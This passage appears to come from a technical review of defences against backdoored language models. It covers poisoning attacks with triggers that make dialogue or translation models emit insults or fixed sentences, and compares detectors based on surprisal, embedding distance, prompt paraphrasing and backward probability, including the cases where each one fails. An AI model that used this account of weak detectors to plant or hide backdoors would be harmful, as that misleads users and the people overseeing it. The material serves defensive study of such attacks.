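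The entropy of the malicious responses depends on the attack. Sun and colleagues attacked translation models as well as dialogue models. For translation, they used the same short malicious sentence every time, so the entropy was zero. When they trained with one poisoned pair for every two clean ones, the models reproduced that sentence almost perfectly, with BLEU scores between 99.6 and 100 out of 100. Those models would therefore have assigned the sentence a surprisal close to zero, and a detector that flagged high surprisal would have missed nearly every attack.

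The dialogue training data had 134,436 different malicious replies. After the same amount of poisoning, the dialogue model's replies to triggered prompts had a BLEU score of at most 4.13. Its normal replies scored only 1.86 before any attack, compared with about 28 for the translation models, so the low score doesn't mean that the attack failed. When many different replies are possible, a model rarely produces the recorded one, whether malicious or not. A particular malicious reply may therefore still have a fairly high surprisal after poisoning, but so does a valid reply to an open prompt.

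As the Microsoft scanner's results suggested, very low surprisal can also be a warning. If a backdoored model answers prompt B with a fixed sentence at a probability of 0.9, that sentence has a surprisal of 0.15 bits, while every normal reply has about 10 bits. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) proposed a test that can catch such cases by flagging inputs whose surprisal is too far above or below the usual value for the training data.

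The most probable outcome can be strange. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the most probable single sequence of a thousand tosses is all heads, but nobody would expect to see it.

However, this test performs badly on the invented example if it uses a single expected value for all prompts. If half of the clean conversations are like A and half like B, the average surprisal is 5.1 bits. The valid replies to both prompts are about 5 bits from that average, while the wrong answers to A are only 1.5 bits from it, so the test would rank the wrong answers as the most normal. The fixed malicious reply to B has the same score as "Paris". The test would need a separate expected value for each prompt.

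A clean model avoids the effect of the backdoor's training, but it may not give the malicious replies very low probabilities either. Sun and colleagues took both the normal and the malicious dialogue replies from the same film subtitles. They looked for lines with several recorded replies, at least one containing a term from the hate-speech dictionary and at least one without any. They then picked one reply of each kind at random and added a trigger to the prompt for the malicious one. Each malicious reply was therefore something a film character had said after the same line, so a clean model trained on subtitles would give many of these insults a reasonable probability.

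The malicious replies in the test set were also longer on average than the clean ones (8.73 versus 6.51). This difference would help a detector based on total surprisal, even though it has nothing to do with malice.

Sun and colleagues state in a footnote that forward probability still has the one-to-many issue, but they did not test a forward-probability detector. Their paper therefore gives a reason to expect the failure in dialogue but does not measure its size.

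### Perplexity and unfamiliar inputs

The most detailed measurements of a similar detector come from summarisation and translation. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) measured how well the perplexity of a model's own output distinguishes unfamiliar kinds of input from familiar ones. They trained one model to summarise BBC news articles and tested it on other news articles, Reddit stories, forum discussions and chats. They trained another to translate from English to French and tested it on text from several other fields.

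They compared perplexity with a method based on embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a neural network represents text internally. To get one embedding for a whole output, they averaged the vectors from the final layer of the model over all the tokens. They then fitted a Gaussian distribution, a multidimensional bell curve with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, to the embeddings of the correct outputs in the training data. The distance of a new output with embedding w from this distribution is

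MD(w) = (w − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (w − μ)

This is the squared Mahalanobis distance. It gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training embeddings vary little. The researchers fitted a second Gaussian to the model's outputs for a broad collection of web text and subtracted the distance to this background from the first distance. A positive result means the output is closer to the background than to the training data. They calculated similar scores for the inputs.

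| Task and unfamiliar data | AUROC, perplexity of output | AUROC, relative distance of output |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: CNN and Daily Mail articles | 0.424 | 0.958 |
| Summaries: articles from 38 publications | 0.665 | 0.962 |
| Summaries: Reddit stories | 0.909 | 0.998 |
| Summaries: forum discussions | 0.800 | 0.993 |
| Summaries: chats | 0.851 | 0.998 |
| Translation: news, 2014 | 0.570 | 0.786 |
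| Translation: online news discussions, two sets | 0.496 and 0.494 | 0.858 and 0.861 |
| Translation: law | 0.392 | 0.355 |
| Translation: medicine | 0.363 | 0.845 |
| Translation: Koran | 0.657 | 0.939 |
| Translation: information technology | 0.343 | 0.951 |
| Translation: subtitles | 0.359 | 0.959 |
| Translation: Reddit comments | 0.633 | 0.922 |

Perplexity worked reasonably well when the texts to be summarised were very different from news. It did worse than guessing on CNN and Daily Mail articles and on most of the translation data. For some CNN articles, the model produced "All images are copyrighted" instead of a summary. A model can respond to an unfamiliar input with a stock phrase like this, and such phrases often have low perplexity.

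The relative distance was far more accurate on almost everything except legal text, which it rated as more familiar than the ordinary test data. No other score that Ren and colleagues tried did much better there. They found that 48.8% of the distinct words in the legal text also occurred in the training data, the highest share of any test set, and suggested that this overlap was the cause. The legal translations were also among the best in quality, so letting them through was correct if the purpose is to catch bad outputs.

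Perplexity was more useful for judging quality on familiar material. Ren and colleagues asked people to rate 100 summaries from each of four datasets and calculated the rank correlation between the ratings and perplexity. The correlation was modest for BBC articles (0.256) and lower for chats (0.068). Combining perplexity with the relative distance raised the correlation on all four datasets together from 0.300 to 0.415.

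Ren and colleagues argue that combining perplexity with embedding distance helps because the two estimate different kinds of uncertainty. They regard perplexity as an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and embedding distance as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of training data. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025), aleatoric uncertainty often arises in language because several responses are equally valid. More training data can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty. On this view, high perplexity may only mean that the prompt has many valid responses.

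These experiments tested unfamiliar inputs rather than malicious dialogue replies, which matters for both methods because a trigger can be hidden in a familiar prompt. Embedding distance is also weak against replies like those of Sun and colleagues. Insults were common in their film subtitles, so an insult's embedding might be well within the normal range for replies in general, even if the insult was a bizarre reply to its prompt. The method also requires access to the model's internal vectors and to examples of its training data, which many defenders don't have.

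*The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) compared ways of estimating how reliable a model's answers are. In tests on one benchmark with Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.63 and the probability of the whole answer had 0.62. Two methods that sample further answers and compare them reached about 0.80. Forward probability was again only slightly better than guessing. It could do better or worse at detecting malicious replies to open prompts, because benchmark questions usually have one correct answer and the mistakes in these tests were the model's own.

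### Whether a better model would solve the problem

In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) reject the entropy explanation and attribute the failures to the models. They argue that a picture of a house number would never turn up in a collection of animals and vehicles, even an infinite one. Its true probability is therefore zero, and a perfect model would give it infinite surprisal. A threshold on surprisal would then work perfectly, whatever the entropy of the photographs. They conclude that if real models give house numbers a high probability, it must be because they have learned the distribution badly.

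Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath show that a model needs only a small error to rate anomalous images as more probable than valid ones, so it can make this mistake and still produce convincing photographs. The same reasoning applies to replies. Suppose there are a million equally likely valid replies and 10,000 anomalous ones that never occur, and a slightly faulty model moves 1% of the total probability from the valid replies to the anomalous ones. Each valid reply now has a probability of 0.99 in a million and each anomalous one has a probability of one in a million, so each anomalous reply is now more probable than each valid one. Yet the average surprisal of valid replies has risen by only about 0.014 bits, from 19.93 to 19.95. With just 100 anomalous replies, moving 0.01% of the probability would be enough, and the usual tests of a model would hardly detect the error.

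*Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) made a similar objection earlier and added that nobody can verify a model's fit from its average surprisal, because that average is the sum of the data's entropy, which is unknown, and the model's divergence from the true distribution. An average of 10 bits could come from a perfect model of very varied data or a poor model of less varied data. This also makes the dispute hard to settle by experiment.

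Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem partly accept the objection. If a perfect model assigned zero probability to the unfamiliar data, the divergence would be infinite and detection would be easy. Real models don't do this, so they agree that poor fit may be part of the explanation and regard the two accounts as complementary.

Ren and colleagues also found evidence that the variety of valid meanings may not be the only cause. Perplexity did worse in translation, where the source sentence largely fixes the meaning, than in summarisation. But they did not measure the entropy of the outputs, and some of the unfamiliar texts may have been more predictable than the familiar ones.

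The objection's main assumption, that anomalous items never occur in normal data, is weak for dialogue. People sometimes name the wrong capital, and characters in films insult each other. Suppose the invented probabilities for A and B are exactly the frequencies with which people give those replies. The model then fits perfectly, with zero divergence from people's replies, but no threshold works for both prompts. Poor fit can worsen this failure but isn't necessary for it.

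A model that departed from people's habits might do better. If it gave each of the ten wrong capitals a probability of one in a million, their surprisal would be 19.9 bits, and the 12-bit threshold would work for both prompts. For a single threshold to work in general, the model would have to make every anomalous reply less probable than the rarest valid reply to the most open prompt. A valid account of a weekend with 15 tokens at 2 bits each has a probability of about one in a billion, so the model would have to give "Lyon" a lower probability than that as an answer to prompt A. If the detector uses the backdoored model, the attacker has trained it to make anomalous replies more probable.

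Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath prove that no detector can be perfect when normal and anomalous data overlap, and show that a less accurate model can then detect anomalies better than the true distribution. In one experiment, they used a trained image model as the source of the normal data, so that they knew the true probabilities. Using those probabilities to detect celebrity faces as anomalies gave an AUROC of 0.96, while a second model, only partly trained on samples from the first, reached 0.98. Predicting normal data well is therefore a different skill from recognising anomalies, and language models are trained mainly to predict.

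Another of their proofs shows that no surprisal score can catch certain attacks, even with a perfect model. If several items are equally probable, an attacker can replace the usual mixture with one of them without changing the distribution of surprisal. Suppose one of the 1,000 valid replies to B is "I went shopping at" a certain store, and the store's owner plants a backdoor that makes a chatbot give this reply every time. Under a clean model, this reply has a surprisal of 10.0 bits, the same as any other valid reply. No single conversation would look unusual, so finding the backdoor would require comparing many conversations and noticing how often the store came up.

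## Comparing the replies to two versions of a prompt

A defender who can run the suspect model can change the prompt slightly, generate a second reply and compare it with the first, instead of judging a reply by its probability. A malicious reply should disappear if the change removes its trigger, while a reply that didn't depend on a trigger should stay much the same. The test uses only text, so it works even when the model's provider hides the token probabilities.

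### Deleting a word or paraphrasing the prompt

Sun and colleagues based their first defence on this idea. The defender uses the suspect model to generate a reply f(x) to the prompt x, then changes the prompt, generates a second reply and measures how much the two replies differ in meaning. If the difference, written Dis, exceeds a threshold, the defender treats x as poisoned.

One variant deletes a single word at a time. If x∖xᵢ is the prompt without its i-th word, the score of that word is

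Score(xᵢ) = Dis(f(x), f(x∖xᵢ))

and the prompt receives the highest score of any of its words:

Score(x) = maxᵢ Score(xᵢ)

Suppose a backdoored model answers "what is cf your name?" with an insult. Deleting "is" leaves the trigger "cf" in place, so the model should still reply with an insult. If "cf" is deleted instead, the model should reply with an ordinary name, so "cf" gets the highest score. A prompt of n words requires n + 1 generations.

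Deletion can't remove a trigger that consists of a sentence structure. The other variant therefore uses a separate model to paraphrase the whole prompt. If x̃ is the paraphrase,

Score(x) = Dis(f(x), f(x̃))

Sun and colleagues measured the change in meaning with BERTScore, which uses the language model BERT to give each token an embedding that depends on the surrounding words. BERTScore matches each token to the most similar one in the other reply and averages the similarities. Two replies can therefore score well without sharing many words.

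Sun and colleagues define Dis as the BERTScore between the two replies and flag a prompt when Dis is above the threshold. But BERTScore is highest when the replies are identical, so the rule as written would flag prompts whose replies did not change. They presumably meant a distance, such as one minus BERTScore. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models*, re-tested the method and flagged low scores, as the argument requires.

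### How valid variety sets off the alarm

The "David" and "John" example comes from a test of this method. The two wordings of the name question got replies with different meanings, so the defence flags "what 's your name?" as poisoned although it has no trigger. Sun and colleagues do not report the BERTScore for this pair. It may have been fairly high, since BERT probably represents common first names in similar ways. A reply such as "I asked you first" would be a clearer example.

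A tiny change in probabilities can change the reply. Suppose a model always gives its most probable reply. For one wording of the prompt, it gives "David" a probability of 3.2% and "John" 3.1%, and for the other wording it reverses them. The two distributions are almost identical, but the reply changes from "David" to "John". If the model instead samples evenly from 32 names, two replies will differ 31 times out of 32 on average, even if the defender doesn't change the prompt.

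Deletion also gives every word a chance to cause a false alarm, because the prompt's score is the maximum over its words. If each deletion had an independent 3% chance of producing a very different reply, the defence would flag 17% of clean six-word prompts and 55% of clean 26-word prompts. Deletion can cause a false alarm even on a narrow prompt, because removing a word can change the question. Without "France", "What is the capital of France?" no longer has "Paris" as its only answer.

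### The benchmark

Sun and colleagues tested the defence on dialogue, where valid outputs for one input can have many different meanings, and on translation, where they can have few. They used film subtitles from OpenSubtitles 2012 for dialogue (41 million clean training pairs) and two English–German sets for translation, IWSLT 2014 (153,000) and WMT 2014 (3.9 million).

They attacked each task with all four kinds of attack from the first section. The insertion attack uses rare strings at random positions as triggers, the syntactic attack uses a sentence structure, and a third attack uses synonyms. The triggerless attack uses poisoned sentences that are close in meaning to the input the attacker wants to hijack.

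In translation, the malicious output was always "you are attacked." The dialogue test is fairly demanding because both the insults and the clean replies were recorded replies to the same lines.

Sun and colleagues ran the defence tests on models trained on one poisoned pair for every two clean ones. The test sets had equal numbers of clean and attacked inputs, 2,000 of each for dialogue. Real traffic would contain far fewer attacks. If one prompt in 10,000 had a trigger, a false-alarm rate of 0.21 would produce about 2,100 false alarms for each attacked prompt.

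### ONION

ONION, which served as a comparison, also deletes words one at a time. As *MSDT* (2022) describes it, the suspicion score of the i-th word is

fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ

where p₀ is the perplexity of the whole input under GPT-2, an early general-purpose language model, and pᵢ is its perplexity without that word. If "what is cf your name?" had a perplexity of 400 and deleting "cf" reduced it to 30, "cf" would score 370. Deleting a useful word such as "is" might raise the perplexity and give a negative score.

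ONION was designed to remove suspicious words before the model reads the input. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) also used it to classify whole inputs, treating a large change in perplexity as a sign of poisoning. Since ONION uses only the input, the number of valid replies can't affect its score.

### False alarms in translation and dialogue

Each cell below gives the false-alarm rate followed by the detection rate.

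| Attack | Data | Deletion | Paraphrase | ONION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | IWSLT | 0.02 / 0.97 | 0.04 / 0.97 | 0.04 / 0.95 |
| Insertion | WMT | 0.04 / 0.98 | 0.03 / 0.98 | 0.07 / 0.97 |
| Insertion | Dialogue | 0.21 / 0.96 | 0.18 / 0.93 | 0.03 / 0.94 |
| Syntactic | IWSLT | 0.45 / 0.70 | 0.06 / 0.92 | 0.47 / 0.58 |
| Syntactic | WMT | 0.38 / 0.57 | 0.05 / 0.95 | 0.40 / 0.58 |
| Syntactic | Dialogue | 0.34 / 0.61 | 0.15 / 0.83 | 0.35 / 0.58 |
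| Synonym | IWSLT | 0.32 / 0.68 | 0.24 / 0.71 | 0.42 / 0.53 |
| Synonym | WMT | 0.28 / 0.65 | 0.19 / 0.82 | 0.37 / 0.67 |
| Synonym | Dialogue | 0.34 / 0.68 | 0.25 / 0.80 | 0.41 / 0.61 |
| Triggerless | IWSLT | 0.44 / 0.52 | 0.23 / 0.78 | 0.48 / 0.52 |
| Triggerless | WMT | 0.48 / 0.52 | 0.35 / 0.72 | 0.47 / 0.55 |
| Triggerless | Dialogue | 0.45 / 0.52 | 0.28 / 0.69 | 0.47 / 0.51 |

(These figures come from the preprint. The shorter table in Sun and colleagues' published version prints the dialogue results for insertion under the syntactic attack, and those for synonyms under the triggerless attack.)

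Translation and dialogue differ most clearly in the insertion results. Both variants caught at least 93% of attacks on every dataset, but they wrongly flagged 2% to 4% of clean inputs in translation and around 20% in dialogue. ONION wrongly flagged only 3% of clean dialogue inputs, so the extra false alarms came from comparing the replies, not from clean dialogue prompts being unusually hard to tell apart from poisoned ones.

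The variety of valid replies is the most likely cause, but prompt length also differs between the tasks. Clean test prompts average about 6 tokens in dialogue, 17 in IWSLT and 26 in WMT. Removing one word from a six-word prompt can change most of its meaning, while removing one from a long sentence changes only a small part of the translation. This may explain some of the deletion variant's false alarms, but it is a weaker explanation for those of the paraphrase variant, which is supposed to preserve the meaning of the whole prompt.

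The contrast is smaller or absent for the other attacks. With the syntactic attack, the paraphrase variant's false-alarm rate was about 0.05 in translation and 0.15 in dialogue, but the deletion variant had more false alarms in translation. With the synonym and triggerless attacks, neither variant did consistently worse in dialogue.

The false alarm rate on clean inputs depends on the attack partly because each attack produced a different model, but probably more because Sun and colleagues tuned the threshold on validation data. When clean and attacked inputs have similar scores, only a low threshold catches many attacks, and it also flags many clean inputs. Against the triggerless attack, the deletion variant caught 52% of attacked dialogue prompts and flagged 45% of clean ones, which is little better than flagging prompts at random. Its high false alarm rate there mostly reflects the lack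 of a useful signal.

The validation data also contained equal numbers of clean and attacked examples. If Sun and colleagues used both halves to choose the threshold, they had an advantage that someone who has just downloaded a model wouldn't have.

### A later test with Llama 2

Chen and colleagues tested the paraphrase variant on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. To find poisoned examples in training data, they first trained a model on the data, which gave it the backdoor. They then translated each input into another language and back, and flagged the example if the model's outputs for the two versions had a low BERTScore. Their data came from two Chinese–English translation datasets and CoQA, a collection of conversational questions about given passages. The attacks used rare words, pairs of interjections such as "well" and "oh", or a sentence structure as triggers.

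The cells again show false alarms followed by detections, here as percentages.

| Data | Rare words | Interjections | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| IWSLT 2017 | 53.7 / 40.0 | 48.9 / 62.8 | 37.9 / 13.0 |
| WMT 2018 | 45.1 / 28.8 | 38.2 / 45.2 | 23.9 / 6.8 |
| CoQA | 74.2 / 61.5 | 38.9 / 91.2 | 49.5 / 85.0 |

In five of the nine cases, the method flagged a larger share of clean examples than of poisoned ones. The attacks in these cases added a short malicious sentence, such as "Get out of my way!", to an otherwise normal output. Chen and colleagues explain that a small malicious addition to a long text has little effect on the score.

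The paraphrasing also often left the trigger in place. When tested as a defence in its own right, round-trip translation removed only 52% of the rare-word triggers in IWSLT and 39% in CoQA. If the trigger remains, both outputs contain the same malicious sentence, which makes them more similar. Paraphrasing also damages clean inputs. A model trained on paraphrased IWSLT inputs scored about 38 on ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap with the correct translation, compared with 52 without paraphrasing. Clean outputs may therefore have changed more than poisoned ones.

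These results limit what the earlier contrast can show. False-alarm rates of 24% to 54% in translation can't be due mainly to a wide choice of valid meanings. A poor paraphrase or an unsuitable threshold can produce rates just as high.

ONION did badly in the same tests, though for a different reason. It caught every rare-word attack but flagged 77% and 85% of clean examples in the two translation sets. Chen and colleagues set its threshold to zero, so it flagged any sentence if removing even one word lowered the perplexity. Comparing outputs took about 52 trillion arithmetic operations per translation example, 47 times as many as ONION.

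### The missing test of forward probability

Sun and colleagues compared five defences: deletion, paraphrase, ONION, round-trip translation of every input, and their own score based on backward probability. None used forward probability, so only the argument in their footnote supports the claim that forward probability suffers from the one-to-many problem.

That argument applies well to a fixed threshold on surprisal, but having two versions of the prompt makes a better baseline possible. The defender could have a clean model compute

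|log₂ p(y|x) − log₂ p(ỹ|x̃)|

where y and ỹ are the suspect model's replies to the original prompt and its paraphrase. If "David" and "John" each have a probability of 1/32, the difference is zero and there is no false alarm.

This score would also work on the two invented prompts from the previous section if the paraphrase removes the trigger. A wrong capital has a surprisal of 6.6 bits and "Paris" has 0.15, a difference of about 6.5 bits. An odd account of a weekend differs from a valid one by 7.6 bits. Two valid replies to the same prompt differ by zero, so a threshold of 3 bits on the difference would produce no errors. The second reply gives the defender an estimate of the normal surprisal for that prompt, which a fixed threshold on a single reply's surprisal does not provide.

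The score would fail when valid replies have very different probabilities. In the earlier example, "I'm Ebenezer." had a surprisal of 16 bits and "I'm John." had 7, so switching between them would look worse than replacing a wrong capital with "Paris". The footnote doesn't establish how often this happens in real dialogue. Without this baseline, the experiments can't show how much of the backward score's advantage comes from reversing the direction of prediction and how much from comparing two versions of the prompt.

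### BLEU has the same weakness

Sun and colleagues also used BLEU to check that each defence preserved normal behaviour. Each prompt had only one recorded reply, so BLEU gives low scores to valid replies that are worded differently. This helps explain why the dialogue model scored below 2 out of 100 even before any attack.

Such low scores make the effects of a defence hard to interpret. After training with inserted triggers, the undefended dialogue model had a BLEU score of 1.25 on clean prompts. Translating every prompt into German and back raised the score to 1.27, so this defence appeared to improve the replies slightly. The deletion and paraphrase variants scored 1.02 and 1.05. Those lower scores are consistent with the variants' false alarms, but BLEU doesn't show whether the new replies were worse or just less similar to the recorded ones.

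The damage from the deletion defence was easier to see in translation. Under the syntactic attack on IWSLT, the defence lowered the model's score on clean inputs from 28.4 to 15.1.

### Comparing sets of replies

An obvious repair is to sample several replies to each version of the prompt and compare the two sets. The comparison has to allow for the variety within each set, which the energy distance from statistics does:

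E = 2B − W − W̃

B is the average distance between a reply to x and a reply to x̃. W is the average distance between two independent replies to x, and W̃ is the same for x̃. If the two versions produce the same distribution of replies, the expected value of E is zero, however varied the replies are.

Suppose the distance is 0 between replies with the same meaning and 1 between any others. If both wordings produce the same 32 equally likely names, B, W and W̃ are all 31/32, so E is zero. If a trigger makes the model give one fixed insult, W falls to 0 and B rises to 1, so E is about 1.03. But if the trigger produces one of 1,000 different insults with equal probability, W is 0.999 and E is only about 0.03. The distance therefore has to reflect that insults resemble each other more than they resemble names. With average distances of 0.4 between insults, 0.2 between names and 0.8 between an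 insult and a name, E would be 1.0.

With ten samples per version, the repair increases the number of generations from two to 20 for the paraphrase variant, and from seven to 70 for deletion on a six-word prompt.

More samples also can't help if a harmless paraphrase really changes the distribution. A model might say "John" 90% of the time for one wording and "David" 90% for the other, with the rest spread over the remaining names. On the simple measure, E would be about 1.6. This is a realistic concern for current chatbots. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* found that rephrasing a survey question considerably increased the variety of tuned models' answers. A defender could use several harmless paraphrases to learn how much the replies normally vary, but this would take still more computation.

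A defender could also pool evidence across prompts. Sun and colleagues' preprint describes a corpus-level defender, which can use past inputs and judge many of them together. A trigger word such as "cf" should change the reply in most prompts that contain it, whereas a valid change in the reply, such as from "David" to "John", should not consistently accompany the same word. Pooling could therefore average out some of the valid variety, but a defender judging a single prompt as it arrives couldn't use it.

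STRIP, an earlier defence for text classifiers, treats a stable output in the opposite way. According to *RAP* (2021), STRIP changes an input several times and checks how random the predictions are. A trigger that survives the changes keeps forcing the same prediction, so low randomness is suspicious. On open dialogue prompts, variety among valid replies would help such a method, because a backdoor's fixed reply would stand out. But the method could flag "What's two plus two?" because the answer never changes, and miss a backdoor that produces many different insults.

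BEAT, from *Probe before You Talk* (2025), is the later method that comes closest to comparing reply distributions. It targets backdoors that switch off a chatbot's refusals. The defender chooses a harmful request as a probe and measures how the distribution of outputs changes when the input under test is joined to it. If that input contains a trigger, the model should stop refusing the probe.

BEAT avoids the one-to-many problem by comparing replies to a probe rather than to an open question, which has many valid replies. A safety-trained model normally refuses the probe, so its replies differ in wording but not in substance. *Probe before You Talk* reported an average AUROC above 0.996 for BEAT across eight attacks and three models.

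The result did not hold when *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) re-tested BEAT against one attack on five model configurations. On four of them, BEAT did no better than chance. The fifth, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained to follow instructions, showed some signal, but BEAT caught only 2% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 5%, fewer than random flagging would. The paper attributes the failures on base models to their lack of safety training. These models did not refuse consistently, so clean inputs changed their replies to the probe more than triggered inputs did.

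Even on models that reliably refuse, BEAT detects only triggers that affect refusals. A backdoor that makes the model answer a question about the weekend with a shop advertisement might not change the model's response to the probe.

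## Backward probability: how well the reply predicts the prompt

"John" and "David" are different answers, but either one makes it easy to guess that somebody has asked for a name. It is much harder to guess the prompt from an insult. Sun and colleagues based their second defence on this difference. It compares how well each reply predicts its own prompt, and ignores whether the two replies mean the same thing. It measures this with the backward probability p(x|y), the probability that a model gives to the prompt after reading the reply.

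### A remedy for bland replies

Researchers first ran dialogue models backwards to make them less boring. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, looked for a way to stop models from answering "I don't know" to everything. (Jiwei Li, the first author, later co-wrote the backdoor paper with Sun.)

After "what is your name?", a model trained on 20 million pairs of subtitle lines gave "I don't know" an average log-probability of −0.91 per token, but "My name is John" only −1.58. A program that picks the most probable reply would therefore choose "I don't know" over the name. About one sentence in 220 in the subtitles contained "I don't know", whereas the probability of informative answers was spread across many alternatives.

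Li and colleagues proposed choosing the reply with the highest pointwise mutual information (PMI) with the prompt, which is log p(y|x) − log p(y). It measures how much the prompt raises the probability of the reply. They added a weight λ to control how heavily the program penalises common replies:

log p(y|x) − λ log p(y)

Bayes' rule gives log p(y) = log p(y|x) + log p(x) − log p(x|y). Substituting this turns the formula into

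(1 − λ) log p(y|x) + λ log p(x|y) − λ log p(x)

The last term is the same for every candidate reply to a given prompt, so it can't affect the choice and they dropped it. Penalising common replies is therefore equivalent to rewarding replies that make the prompt easy to guess.

They tried both versions. Subtracting log p(y) penalised fluent sentences as well as common ones and sometimes produced ungrammatical replies, so they applied the penalty only to the first few words. In the version with backward probability, a program can't use p(x|y) to choose the next word because it can't compute p(x|y) until the reply is complete. They instead had the ordinary model write a long list of candidates, then reordered the list with the help of a second model of the same design, trained on the same pairs with prompts and replies swapped.

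On Twitter conversations, reordering raised the BLEU score from 4.31 to 5.22 and more than doubled the share of distinct two-word sequences, from 0.107 to 0.270. Judges who compared replies to 1,000 messages preferred the reordered ones by a small but statistically significant margin. On film subtitles, BLEU rose only from 1.28 to 1.44, an increase of about 12% (the paper prints 28%). Li and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to the lists of candidates. Four stock phrases, including "I don't know" and "Oh my god", made up 32% of the ordinary model's output on the subtitles, so the candidates given to the backward model often varied little.

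Some of the chosen replies were on topic but didn't answer the question. When a Twitter user asked how long it took to learn a drill, the ordinary model replied "I don't even know" and the reordered list put "Like 2 weeks ago!!" first. A reply that mentions time makes a question about time easier to guess, even if it answers a different question. High backward probability is therefore stronger evidence that a reply is on topic than that it is right.

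### The score

To turn this into a detector, Sun and colleagues train a backward model on clean conversations, again with prompts and replies swapped. The defender then alters the prompt x to get x̃, as in their first defence, and collects the suspect model's replies y and ỹ to the two versions. The score is

Score(x) = |log p(x|y) − log p(x̃|ỹ)| / |x|

where |x| is the length of the prompt in tokens. A high score suggests that x is poisoned.

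For a clean prompt, "John" and "David" should predict the two versions of the name question about equally well, so the score should be close to zero. If the prompt has a trigger, the original gets an insult and the altered version gets a name, so the two backward probabilities should differ widely. Sun and colleagues describe this as turning a one-to-many problem into a many-to-one problem, since the different valid replies all predict the same prompt. They expect the score to work for any trigger.

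Like the first defence, this one needs only text from the suspect model. A separate model computes the score, so the attacker's training doesn't directly distort it. Sun and colleagues don't state whether they deleted words or paraphrased the prompt when they tested the score. That choice affects both how much computation the score needs and what it measures.

### What Bayes' rule reveals about the score

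By Bayes' rule, p(x|y) = p(x) × p(y|x) / p(y). Taking logarithms gives

log p(x|y) = log p(x) + PMI(x, y)

so the backward probability depends on how common the prompt is and on how closely the reply is tied to it. (The equation holds exactly for a single consistent set of probabilities. Separately trained forward and backward models will satisfy it only roughly.)

Suppose that "What is your name?" makes up one in a thousand prompts, so p(x) = 0.001, and that four possible replies have these invented probabilities:

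| Reply | Forward probability | Probability over all prompts | PMI | Backward probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "John" | 0.02 | 0.0001 | 7.6 bits | 0.2 |
| "David" | 0.004 | 0.00002 | 7.6 bits | 0.2 |
| "I don't know" | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 bits | 0.001 |
| An unrelated insult | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | −3.3 bits | 0.0001 |

"John" is five times as probable as "David" after this question, but it is also five times as common in general, so the two names have the same backward probability. The number of valid names doesn't affect backward probability either. If there were a hundred times as many, each would be a hundred times rarer both after the question and overall, and its backward probability would still be 0.2. The method therefore avoids the one-to-many problem, at least for replies that are specific to their prompt.

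"I don't know" is a valid reply, but it is equally likely after any prompt in this example, so it gives no information about which prompt came before it. Its backward probability is therefore p(x), or 0.001. The names have a surprisal of 2.3 bits, "I don't know" has 10.0 and the insult has 13.3, so the valid bland reply looks almost as odd as the insult. Forward probability would do better on this prompt, with the three valid replies between 5.6 and 8.0 bits and the insult at 16.6.

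Sun and colleagues use the difference between two backward probabilities, so the result depends on which pair of replies the defender gets. The table below assumes that the two versions of the prompt are equally common and each five tokens long.

| Reply to the original prompt | Reply to the altered prompt | Score, in bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| "John" | "David" | 0 |
| "John" | "I don't know" | 1.5 |
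| Insult | "John" | 2.2 |
| Insult | "I don't know" | 0.7 |

With a threshold of 1 bit per token, the detector would flag the harmless change from "John" to "I don't know" and miss the insult in the last row. The threshold would have to be between 1.5 and 2.2 to avoid false alarms here, and the detector would still miss that insult. Such false alarms could be common with a model that uses stock phrases as often as the one Li and colleagues trained. But if a clean prompt gets a bland reply both times, the score is close to zero, so there is no false alarm.

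### The prompt's own contribution

Li and colleagues could ignore log p(x) because they compared replies to the same prompt. A detector compares different prompts, and even the two versions of one prompt can have very different probabilities. Applying Bayes' rule to both versions gives

log p(x|y) − log p(x̃|ỹ) = [log p(x) − log p(x̃)] + [PMI(x, y) − PMI(x̃, ỹ)]

The expression in the first pair of brackets measures how much more or less probable the prompt becomes after the alteration, regardless of the replies. This is close to what ONION measures with perplexity. If "what is cf your name?" has a probability of one in a billion and removing "cf" raises it to one in a thousand, the difference is 20 bits, or 3.3 bits per token for a six-token prompt. That difference alone would make the detector flag the prompt, even if the model answered "John" both times.

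Unusual prompts from innocent users can trigger the same alarm. A paraphrase model would probably turn "wats yuor naem" into "what's your name?", which is far more probable, so the score would be high even though the reply was fine.

Deleting a word also usually makes the prompt more probable, because a shorter prompt has fewer token probabilities to multiply. If the deleted word had a surprisal of 8 bits and the rest of a six-word prompt stayed equally predictable, the score would be 1.3 bits per token even with no trigger and no change in the reply. The defender could calibrate for this on clean prompts, but the size of the effect varies from word to word.

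Subtracting log p(x) and log p(x̃) before comparing the two versions would remove these errors and leave only the difference in PMI, but the defender would need a third model to estimate how common each prompt is. "I don't know" would still be 7.6 bits below the names, so the problem with bland replies would remain.

### Reported results

Sun and colleagues' published paper gives the backward score's results for two attacks on each dataset. Some of the attack labels appear to be wrong, as they do in the rival defences' results, so the next table uses the preprint's labels. The table's last two columns give BLEU scores for how closely the model's replies to attacked prompts resembled the malicious replies, without and with the defence.

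| Data | Attack | False alarms / detections | Similarity to malicious replies, no defence | With the backward score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IWSLT | Syntactic | 0.04 / 0.93 | 99.86 | 2.7 |
| IWSLT | Triggerless | 0.12 / 0.88 | 99.65 | 3.9 |
| WMT | Syntactic | 0.03 / 0.95 | 99.8 | 3.3 |
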